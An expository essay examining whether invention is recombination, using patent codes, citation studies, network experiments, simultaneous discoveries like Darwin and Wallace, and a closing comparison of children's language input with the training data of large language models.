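The same arithmetic shows why contact between groups could matter. Suppose two isolated villages each have 50 ideas, with none in common. Each village can make 1,225 pairs, for a total of 2,450. Once the villages start to talk, they can make 4,950 pairs from the same 100 ideas.

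Most of these pairs are useless, and someone has to find the useful ones. A person who tested one combination a day would finish 45 pairs in under seven weeks, but 4,950 pairs would take more than 13 years and the 161,700 triples more than 440. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, therefore argued that the ultimate limit on economic growth is people's ability to turn a mass of possible ideas into usable ones. The economist Charles Jones, who compares ideas to recipes, likewise treats the number of possible combinations as practically infinite.

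Even if inventors had unlimited time to test combinations, the best one would improve much more slowly than the number of combinations grows. Suppose that the value of each pair is random and follows the Gumbel distribution that Henrich used for learners. On average, the best of 45 pairs then exceeds the most common value by $4.4\beta$, and the best of 4,950 exceeds it by $9.1\beta$. A 110-fold increase in pairs roughly doubles the advantage of the best one. Real inventors may do better because they don't pick pairs at random, but the calculation shows why the number of possible combinations can grow enormously without a similar increase in good inventions.

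### What patent codes record

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) measured recombination in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners give each patent one or more of about 161,000 codes, each for a particular technology. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above a certain temperature for measuring or testing.

Over the whole period, 77% of patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% by 2010. About 60% of patents introduced a set of codes that no earlier patent had used, and the rest reused an existing set. These proportions barely changed over two centuries, even though new codes became much rarer after about 1870. Youn and colleagues concluded that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

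The 60% is only a rough measure of recombination. Youn and colleagues count a single code as a set, so the first patent to use a new code on its own adds to the total without combining anything. A patent with many codes can also count as new because of one minor addition. The 40% presumably includes many incremental improvements, but it can also include patents that combine old parts in a new way under the same codes as an earlier patent.

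The scarcity of new codes is harder to interpret. According to Youn and colleagues, patents had used about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century. That leaves only about 11,000 for everything since, including aeroplanes, transistors and genetic engineering. Some codes must therefore be too broad to capture much of what was new in the twentieth century. Examiners also apply each new code to any older patents that fit, so a technology can seem older than people at the time would have thought.

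Codes also cover only the features that make a patent new, not everything else the invention needs. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent was for a way of controlling a flying machine, so its codes don't list all the technologies in their aeroplane. These omissions make recombination look less common than it is. Inventions that people kept secret or couldn't patent are missing, and the codes don't record whether an inventor was lucky.

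*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, also measured how far apart the combined technologies were. Codes belong to 474 broad classes, and in about 44% of patents with several codes, all the codes came from one class. This proportion fell to about 30% after the Second World War but has since risen to about half. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, a breakthrough, had 20 of its 24 codes in a single class. Inventors often combine things that specialists in one field already know, which requires less contact between distant groups than the two-village example suggests.

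### Unusual combinations in science

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for recombination in the reference lists of 17.9 million scientific papers. They recorded which journals each paper cited together, then shuffled the citations at random to see how often each pair would occur by chance. They classed a paper as highly conventional if its typical pair was more common than the typical pair in at least half of all papers. They classed it as novel if roughly a tenth or more of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance.

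Uzzi and colleagues counted a paper as a "hit" if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. Only about 7% of papers were both highly conventional and novel, but these became hits 9.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for papers that were only conventional, 5.3% for those that were only novel and 2.1% for those that were neither. They concluded that high-impact science usually adds a few unusual combinations to a very familiar base.

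They called this pattern nearly universal, but the result depends on how they shuffled the citations. In *Co-citations in context*, Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) point out that a shuffle across all of science can swap a physics reference for one in genetics or philosophy. In one test, a set of applied physics papers that had cited a single work on genetics cited 1,496 after the shuffle. This makes pairs from within a field artificially rare in the shuffled data, so they look unusually common in the real data.

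When Bradley and colleagues shuffled citations only within a field, highly cited papers tended to be conventional in immunology and metabolism but novel in applied physics. Although the study covers only three fields, this variation casts doubt on a universal rule. Fontana, Iori and colleagues, in *New and atypical combinations*, tested such novelty measures on 230,854 physics articles and found that unusual pairings overlap with interdisciplinarity. A paper may therefore score as novel because it cites several disciplines, even if it has no new idea.

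Citations are also an imperfect measure of success, especially for comparing teams. Uzzi and colleagues found unusual pairings in 49.7% of papers by three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of those by one author. This fits the idea that people with different knowledge combine more, but larger groups of authors have also read more papers they could cite and know more colleagues who may cite theirs. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found that large teams tended to build on recent, popular work, while small teams more often produced work that later researchers cited instead of what came before it. Large teams may therefore be better than small ones at combining existing knowledge but worse at replacing it.

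### Could any invention fail to be a recombination?

Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, cites an analysis by the philosopher Paul Thagard of 100 major discoveries and 100 inventions, which found that all 200 were combinations. The result is less impressive because it is hard to imagine an invention that would have failed the test. A wheel on an axle is a disc combined with a rod, and any sentence is a combination of words. *On innovation*, a blog post about novelty in biology and culture, similarly argues that what looks new at one level of description is nearly always a recombination at a lower one.

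At its broadest, then, the claim that all inventions are recombinations is close to untestable. It also doesn't explain why some combinations succeed. Simonton defines the creativity of an idea as

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

where $p$ is how readily the idea comes to mind, $u$ is how useful it proves and $v$ is how well the person knew beforehand that it would work. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with $p = 0.2$, $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.5$ scores 0.32, while a brilliant-looking machine that can't work scores zero. Nearly all combinations are obvious or useless, so a theory of invention has to explain how people find and recognise the rest.

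Narrower versions of the claim are easier to test, including one about growth. According to *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, if each invention can become part of further combinations, the number of inventions should grow faster than exponentially. In Youn and colleagues' data, the number of patents grew only approximately exponentially. Weitzman's limit on testing could explain the difference, although patent numbers also depend on the law and on how many people apply.

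Another test is to count new parts separately from new combinations of old ones. This is hard in most industries, but Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, argues that the distinction is clear in pharmaceuticals, where a company can discover a new building block or assemble existing ones into a product. Teng finds that recombination has become more important, but that new building blocks are more valuable. The result is useful because it could have gone the other way, though drugs may not be typical of technology.

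Discoveries can give inventors new parts to combine. The economist Brian Arthur argues in *The structure of invention* (2007) that an invention may begin with a newly discovered phenomenon, which fits Derex's explanation of why human culture remains open-ended. Wilhelm Röntgen needed existing equipment to discover X-rays, but nobody could have listed X-rays as something to combine before he noticed them. The evidence supports the view that most modern patents mainly rearrange known technologies, but it does not show that recombination alone would have kept technology advancing.

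### Why full connection can hurt

Contact lets people combine ideas, but Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that a network in which everyone talks to everyone else is not the best one for invention. In a fully connected group, everyone sees the first promising solution and copies it. They then improve it until it beats the early versions of other approaches, including some that would eventually have been better. The group also ends up with fewer different ideas to combine.

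Their example is the electric car. More than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but Ford's Model T, introduced in 1908, was cheaper and could travel further. Electric cars then almost disappeared for a century. Too much contact may not have been to blame. Drivers had good reasons to choose the Model T, and modern electric cars depend on batteries that engineers developed largely for other products. A less connected country might have kept building electric cars without making them much better.

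In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd used an experiment to isolate the effect of the network. Groups of six people played a computer game in which they combined ingredients to make remedies for a virus. The game had two separate lines of improvement, and the most powerful remedies required products from both. In some groups, everyone could learn from everyone else, while others were split into subgroups with limited contact.

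In the fully connected groups, people copied whoever was ahead, so the whole group tended to follow one line. The partly connected groups kept more variety, and some combined the two lines into complex remedies that no fully connected group produced.

This result depends on the structure of the game, because Derex and Boyd designed it so that the best remedies came from combining the two lines. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite across 256 online sessions in which groups of 16 searched a hidden map for the best place to drill for oil. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better than those with slower networks, even though that kind of map should have favoured slow ones. But nobody can improve a good drilling site by combining it with another. Isolation seems more useful when separate groups develop parts that later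 fit together.

Muthukrishna and Henrich add that real societies are far less connected than laboratory groups, and infer that more contact would probably still help. This is plausible for most of history, but they don't measure how close any real society is to the best level of contact, which may differ between problems.

### Networks among foragers

Hunter-gatherers typically live in small camps and often visit or move between them, which could give them both variety and contact. In a 2017 study, Andrea Migliano and colleagues used wireless sensors to record who spent time near whom within camps of Agta foragers in the Philippines and BaYaka foragers in the Congo Basin. A few strong friendships between unrelated people linked the families, and these friendships predicted shared knowledge better than family ties did.

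In *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution* (2020), Migliano's team extended the method to contact between Agta camps. One network covered 53 adults in seven forest camps, whom the team followed for a month, and another covered camps on the coast. The team then simulated the invention of a medicine on these networks, using a task much like Derex and Boyd's. The simulated people combined plants along two lines and needed products of both to make the best medicine.

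They reached it in about 250 rounds on the forest network and about 500 on the coastal one. With everyone connected to everyone else, it took roughly 500 to 700 rounds. Families and camps explored different combinations, and visitors later brought them together.

This study simulated inventions on real Agta networks. It shows that these networks would suit a problem whose solution combines two separate lines of discovery, but it does not show that the Agta invent more than people with other networks. It also uses an unrealistic comparison, a society in which all 53 people instantly share every discovery. Comparing several kinds of partly connected network would be more informative.

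In *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (2021), Mauricio Cantor and colleagues simulated a similar task on six kinds of network, from random ones to nested groups like those of foragers. They varied the number of people and the number of contacts per person separately. More structured networks could help people combine ideas into valuable products, but the products also spread more slowly on them and were more likely to die out. The outcome depended heavily on whether discoverers told all their contacts at once or one at a time. No kind of network is best at both finding an invention and keeping it, which matters for small societies that risk losing what they know.

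### Cities, railways and immigrants

Modern records let researchers check whether more contact between people goes with more inventions. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo and colleagues compared patents with population in 331 US metropolitan areas. Patents rose in proportion to $N^{1.27}$, where $N$ is population. A city twice the size of another therefore had about 2.4 times as many patents, or 21% more per person.

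More contact could explain this, but so could the movement of people and companies. Inventive people go to large cities for work, and firms put their laboratories where they can recruit. In *Invention in the city* (2007), Bettencourt, Lobo and Deborah Strumsky found that individual inventors were about as productive in small cities as in large ones, but that large cities had more inventors per resident. The structure of inventors' collaboration networks explained little of the difference between cities. This is hard to reconcile with Henrich and Muthukrishna's claim that the same person will look more creative in a larger network, unless city life leads people to invent who would not have done so elsewhere.

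Henrich and Muthukrishna cite other work that tries to separate these explanations. Using US records from 1880 to 1940, Max Winkler and colleagues took the variety of surnames in each county as a rough measure of how diverse its residents' backgrounds were. People with the same surname produced more patents in counties with more varied surnames. Ambitious members of a family may have moved to such counties, so the researchers also used changes in immigration that depended on events such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways. This analysis also linked diversity to more patents. But railways bring customers and investment too, which can encourage invention without any exchange of ideas. The same problem affects another finding Henrich and Muthukrishna cite, that patents per person doubled in the two decades after trains reached a county.

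A test in the other direction comes from 1924, when the United States sharply limited immigration from eastern and southern Europe. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that patenting then dropped by two thirds across 36 fields in which eastern Europeans had been active, and that patenting by native-born Americans fell by 62%. The Depression began five years later, but a general slump can't easily explain the result, because Petra Moser and Shmuel San, who did the study, compared these fields with others. The fall among native-born inventors is the stronger evidence, because losing immigrants would reduce the total even if nobody learned from them. That fall could still reflect the loss of employers and teachers as well as of new ideas to combine.

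In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patents and found that teams whose members lived far apart were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place. The researchers measured breakthroughs by citation patterns, though, and people may choose distant partners for different kinds of project.

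### When the bars closed

In *Bar Talk*, Michael Andrews used US state bans on alcohol, many of which predated the start of national Prohibition in 1920, to study a change in social contact that inventors had not chosen. Some counties were already dry, so a state ban closed bars only in the others. If people exchanged ideas in bars, patenting should have fallen in the newly dry counties compared with those that were already dry.

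Patenting fell by 8 to 18% a year. The drop was largest in the first three years, and patenting then recovered, perhaps because people found other places to meet. The drop was smaller among women, who went to saloons less often. This difference makes a general economic decline a less likely explanation, although women and men also invented different things and worked in different trades.

Counties that kept their bars until the state closed them were not a random sample, and they may have had more breweries, more immigrants or a stronger objection to the law, any of which could have affected patenting. Less drinking could also have changed people's work, though one might expect sobriety to increase patenting. The timing and the smaller effect among women make lost conversation the most likely explanation for at least part of the drop.

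Andrews also found that as inventors rebuilt their social lives, they collaborated with new people and patented in new areas of technology. The number of inventions recovered within a few years, but the change in their subjects lasted.

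## What does simultaneous discovery say about individual brilliance?

If inventors mostly combine ideas that are already circulating, people who know the same things should sometimes make the same discovery independently. History has many examples of such multiple discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and the US Patent Office received claims to the telephone from Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray on the same day. Muthukrishna and Henrich use cases like these to argue that innovation doesn't depend on heroic geniuses.

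### Darwin and Wallace

One of Russell and Muthukrishna's cases is evolution by natural selection. They point out that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Both had also read Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, a bestseller about how species change, and both had explored groups of islands, where neighbouring islands often have similar but distinct species. In 1858 Wallace was collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago when he caught a fever. Russell and Muthukrishna write that between bouts he thought of Malthus and realised that the fittest would survive in every generation. He sent an essay to Darwin, whose friends presented it to the Linnean Society in London that July, together with extracts from Darwin's unpublished work.

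The dates don't quite fit this list of shared influences. Darwin read Malthus in 1838 and finished a long essay on natural selection in the summer of 1844. Chambers's book came out that October, so it can't have given Darwin the idea, though it did encourage Wallace to look for a cause of evolution. Wallace also wasn't completely independent of Darwin. He had read Darwin's account of the voyage of the *Beagle*, and Darwin had told him in a letter that he had spent twenty years studying how species differ, but had not revealed his answer. Of the many thousands of people who had read Malthus, very few had also spent years comparing animals from different islands.

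Darwin's and Wallace's theories overlapped but differed. Darwin compared natural selection to the way breeders choose which animals to mate, while Wallace argued in his essay that we can learn little about wild animals from domestic ones. Historians still disagree about whether Wallace was describing competition between individuals, as Darwin was, or mainly between varieties. Darwin also thought that females' choice of mates explained traits such as bright plumage, an explanation Wallace later largely rejected. From the 1860s Wallace argued that natural selection couldn't account for the human mind, and Darwin strongly disagreed. If Darwin had died young, biologists would probably still have learned about natural selection, but with different evidence and a different account of human beings.

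### From 148 cases to a general rule

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The cases run from 1420 to 1901, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*. AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, reports their conclusion that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

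The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 cases. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he suggested that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. He called these singletons and thought they were the cases that needed explaining. The physicist Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other people made them again. If he had published promptly, they would have looked like singletons.

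Merton also pointed to how much scientists worry that somebody else will publish first. As the historian Brooke explains the argument, they worry because most discoveries made by one person would have been made by others too if that person had not published first. But this makes the claim hard to refute, because a discovery by two people supports it and a discovery by one person counts as one that others would have made later.

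Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more cautious. He accepted that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified because historians rarely know how many people tried to solve a problem and failed. He therefore warned funders against treating duplicated research as waste. If they paid only one team to work on each problem, a discovery that had seemed inevitable might not happen for a long time. Duplication also helps a discovery get noticed. When Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, described something very like natural selection in 1831, in the appendix to a book about growing timber for ships, hardly anyone noticed.

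### What chance alone would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that multiples can be common even if no discovery is inevitable. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. Some apples attract several hands and others attract none. If the apples are discoveries waiting for somebody to make them, and $\mu$ is the average number of successful attempts per discovery, the proportion that exactly $k$ people make follows the Poisson distribution:

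$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

When there are as many attempts as available discoveries, $\mu = 1$. About 37% of the discoveries then have one discoverer and 26% have two or more. Multiples therefore make up 42% of the discoveries people make, even though about 37% of the available discoveries go unmade. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this approach from the late 1970s. He argued in a later book that genius and the spirit of the times matter mainly because they help or limit a process that depends on chance combinations of ideas.

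If every discovery were inevitable, $\mu$ would have to be much higher. With $\mu = 5$, fewer than 1% of discoveries would remain unmade, and a typical discovery would have four or five discoverers. Merton's 264 cases look much more like what $\mu = 1$ would produce.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected by chance if $\mu = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
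| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

This agreement is weaker evidence for chance than it seems, because publication stops other people from looking. Ten people might be close to finding an idea whose preconditions are all in place, but if news of the first discovery spreads within weeks, only one or two of them will finish in time. The historical record would then contain mostly ideas with one or two independent discoverers, even though those ideas were almost certain to be found.

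The last row of the table doesn't fit the simple model. Eleven discoveries had six or more discoverers, but by chance we would expect only about one such case in two lists of this size. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similar long tail in four collections of multiples, including Merton's, Simonton's larger collection of 1,434 cases, and one of similar protein structures. A long tail suggests that $\mu$ varies, with some problems attracting many capable people and others almost none. We would expect roughly this pattern if some ideas are riper than others.

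Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their data can't show this, since no collection of multiples includes the discoveries that nobody made. Their fourth collection also depends on a doubtful measure, a score that is high when later researchers tend to cite a paper without citing the earlier work behind it. High-scoring papers are treated as versions of one discovery if they share the same most-cited reference. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that this kind of score can hide true multiples, because if one co-discoverer cites the other, later papers that cite both will lower the score of the one that cited the other.

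Timing can also help distinguish ripe ideas from lucky discoveries. A ripe idea should appear several times soon after the last thing it depends on becomes available, whereas lucky discoveries should be more scattered. In the mid-1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently predicted the position of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, of which astronomers had recently built up a good record. It is hard to explain their predictions as a coincidence.

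### Were they the same discovery?

According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea. The list credits five people with each inventing the steamboat, but they built different boats with different engines. The number of multiples depends heavily on how broadly the compiler describes each invention, since a particular arrangement of boiler and paddles may have only one inventor.

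Oxygen, another of Muthukrishna and Henrich's examples, shows that co-discoverers can also disagree about what they have found. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley both produced the gas, but Priestley thought it was ordinary air without phlogiston, a substance he believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier worked out that the gas was a separate substance that combines with things as they burn. His work wasn't independent of Priestley's, because Priestley had told him about the experiment over dinner in Paris in 1774.

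Recent lists have the same problem. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory and a report of her measurements, so the two pairs were not working independently. Franklin had come close to the structure on her own, which may still show that someone else would soon have found it.

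### How often do scientists duplicate one another?

Lists of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because they leave out the discoveries that were made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that give better estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody else had published their result first at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance for each project was about 2.5%. Patents suggest a much lower rate. Until 2013, the US patent office held a formal contest when two parties claimed the same invention. It decided only 1,329 of these contests between 1998 and 2014, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

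The management researcher Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later papers repeatedly cite together in the same brackets, which suggests that both report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Many had similar wording and appeared back to back in the same journal issue. Bikard calls them "idea twins" and compares them to human twins, because researchers can study how the same idea fares in different surroundings. The method can't reliably measure how often simultaneous discovery happens, because it misses papers with few citations.

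Structural biology comes closest to a complete count of simultaneous discoveries. Researchers who determine a protein's structure have to deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had deposited the same structure before any rival's version became public. These races involved about 5% of all projects. Some teams presumably gave up before depositing a structure, so the true amount of duplication was higher.

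Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average estimated a 27% chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication. The actual figure was about 3%. Merton's argument from scientists' worries is therefore weak, at least in this field, where scientists worry about rivals far more than the record justifies.

These rates are much lower than the 42% in Price's example, but they cover ordinary research. In Hill and Stein's earlier data, papers on structures that several teams had solved received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Stein (2021) reports that proteins which looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, and that teams finished work on them faster but less carefully. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

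Clancy calculates that if a discoverer drops an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that it will still be unpublished after 20 years. If the chance of publication is 10% a year, as it might be for an obviously important problem, that falls to 12%. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, although new tools and knowledge could raise it. It still suggests that the discoveries most likely to be lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

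### When scientists can't read their rivals

When war cuts scientists off from one another, it allows a rough test of whether separate groups make the same discoveries. If ideas arise simply because the time is right for them, separated communities should keep making the same discoveries. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger of the First World War, when foreign journals arrived late or not at all. Before 1914, the titles of American papers were about as similar to those of papers from Germany and its allies as to those of other American papers. During the war, American titles became steadily less similar to the German and allied ones.

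Mathematicians in the Soviet Union and the United States spent much longer partially isolated from each other. Andrei Kolmogorov developed major results on probability from the 1930s and built a school in Moscow that attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold. According to research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran that Clancy quotes, American mathematicians did far less work in the areas where these two were strongest than the size of their profession would suggest. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years.

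This is good evidence that capable people can miss available ideas for decades. But the arrival of Soviet work had little effect on the total number of American papers or on how often people cited them. Americans may have already learned of the most important Soviet results or found them independently. Kolmogorov also had talented students around him, so we can't use his case to separate the effect of one exceptional person from that of the network he created.

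### What happens when a star dies?

Unexpected deaths provide more direct evidence of how much individuals matter. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly or early. After a scientist died, the collaborators' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. The decline depended more on how close a collaborator's research topics were to the scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place, which suggests that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas.

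In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened across whole fields after 452 stars died while still active. The stars' collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The newcomers also drew on different earlier research. Stars evidently affect which discoveries researchers make in their fields, but their presence may also discourage people with other ideas. Some of that influence probably comes from their position and allies rather than their brilliance.

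Researchers also differ enormously in how much they produce. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of authors who publish $n$ papers falls roughly as $1/n^2$, so for every hundred authors with one paper there is about one with ten. Smaller differences in talent can produce such a gap. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper depends on several abilities that multiply together, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a result and persisting after criticism. Someone 50% better at each of eight such things would produce $1.5^8$, or about 26, times as much.

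Reputation widens the gap further. When a well-known laboratory won one of Hill and Stein's races against a little-known one, it received 65% of the citations to the two papers, compared with only 46% for a little-known laboratory that won. Because both teams had solved the same structure, much of this difference can't be due to the discovery itself.

Luck matters too, but it doesn't seem to fully explain scientists' success. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found in 2016 that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. But some scientists' papers were cited more than others' throughout their careers. This could reflect talent, or lasting advantages such as a good laboratory.

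### Could anyone have done it?

Multiples support the claim that no particular person was indispensable to the discoveries in question, but they don't show that anyone could have made them. The people who independently reach a discovery are nearly always experts who have worked on the problem for years, and some are exceptional. Merton found that at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries were also made independently by other scientists, 30 in total, several of them as eminent as he was. He concluded that a genius does the work of "a considerable array" of other scientists, which makes geniuses replaceable but still extremely valuable.

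Multiples also don't rule out that talent affects when a discovery happens. Suppose an ordinary expert has a 2% chance per year of solving a problem, and a brilliant one is as effective as ten ordinary experts. In a field with 50 ordinary experts, the problem takes about a year to solve on average, and adding the brilliant one saves only two months. With just two ordinary experts, it takes about 25 years, and adding the brilliant one reduces this to about four. In either field, others would eventually make the discovery without the brilliant expert, but in the smaller one it would take about two decades longer.

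Natural selection looks more like a discovery in the smaller field. Darwin kept his theory almost entirely private after 1838, so his success didn't discourage anyone else from looking for one. Malthus's essay was in print throughout, and naturalists were travelling more widely than ever, but another twenty years passed before Wallace reached the same idea.

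## Should inherited culture count as training data when humans and AI systems are compared?

When Wallace worked out natural selection, he drew on Malthus, Chambers and Darwin as well as his own years of collecting. Almost everything people know similarly combines what they learned from others with their own experience, which makes it hard to compare human learning with that of language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text. The usual comparison is between the words one person has heard and read and all the text developers used to train a model. It makes people look far better because they need far fewer words, but it leaves out the work earlier generations did to discover what that person learned from others.

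These comparisons measure sample efficiency, which is how much a learner achieves for a given amount of experience or data.

### How large is the gap?

All-day recordings of American families suggest that young children hear a few million adult words a year, so a 13-year-old would have heard roughly 50 million to 100 million. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) say that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words.

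Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English has about four tokens for every three words. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the American company Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, quotes about 15 trillion, some of them from images, for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model built on an earlier model that had already been trained. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3 in 2025. The companies with the strongest models rarely publish a figure.

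Seventeen trillion tokens are about 13 trillion words, or 130,000 times a child's 100 million. For Qwen 3 the ratio is about 270,000. Older estimates are lower because training corpora were smaller. Warstadt and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023, say that language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as children. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts the gap at four or five orders of magnitude.

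In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes 200 million tokens for a person by adulthood and tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. He calls the difference "close to a million fold", which is at the high end of the range he assumes. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion.

These ratios compare only inputs. A large language model can translate between dozens of languages, write software and answer questions about medicine, and no 13-year-old can do all that. To compare sample efficiency, we need to know how much text a model requires to match a child at the same task.

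### What can a model learn from a child's share of text?

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers provide a corpus of speech to children, stories, film subtitles, conversation and simple encyclopedia articles. Since 2025 they have also limited how many times a model can be trained on the same text, usually to ten.

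*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. One test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ slightly and checks whether a model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Some of the small models came close on it to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which had trained on trillions of tokens. They did worse than both Llama and people on comprehension tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of basic world knowledge, most scored only a few points above guessing.

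This pattern makes sense because nearly every sentence contains evidence about grammar, while a particular fact may appear only once in 100 million words, or never. Ethan Wilcox and his co-authors (2025) similarly conclude that a model can learn robust grammar from about as much data as a person gets, though not yet in the way people learn it.

The organisers also wanted to test whether models could learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, but this ability didn't develop reliably with so little text. They cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the size of a BabyLM corpus. Current language models therefore seem to need a great deal of training text before they can learn from a few examples.

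Results for 2026 are provisional because the workshop takes place in late October. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) lists the best grammar scores on the 6 May leaderboard as about 81% for English, 82% for Dutch and 79% for Chinese. Models trained on about as many words as a child encounters still know very little about the world. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest world-knowledge score in the 100-million-word category is 59.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

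### What else goes into each learner?

Frank suggests that children may need less language than AI systems do because they already have some concepts, can connect words with what they see, and learn by interacting with people. A full comparison therefore needs to include more than the number of words each receives.

| Entry | Child | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | Up to 100 million words by age 13, plus sight, sound, touch and movement | Tens of trillions of tokens of text, sometimes with images |
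| Teaching | Demonstrations, corrections, lessons and answers to questions | Human feedback, including example answers, ratings and practice tasks |
| Earlier trial and error | The lives of the people who worked out what adults now teach | The same lives, through text, plus synthetic data from earlier models |
| Design of the learner | Genetic evolution | Researchers' search over designs and training settings |

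Counting sight could greatly change the first row. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 13 years of waking life, that comes to about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits. If a token carries roughly four bits of information, Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens contain about $7 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so just one of the child's retinas has sent about 35 times as much.

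Dwarkesh estimates the child's sensory experience at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than the text used to train a leading model. The two estimates differ so much because most of what the eye sends to the brain is repetition, and there is no agreed way to convert sensory experience into an equivalent amount of text.

He also argues that sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence about the senses together, since a blind child still hears, touches things and moves around. His claim that deaf people who sign take in far less language is doubtful. Ursula Bellugi and Susan Fischer found in 1972 that signers conveyed ideas about as fast as speakers, although they used fewer signs than speakers used words. The homesigners'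 trouble with exact numbers suggests that access to a shared language matters more than the amount of sensory data.

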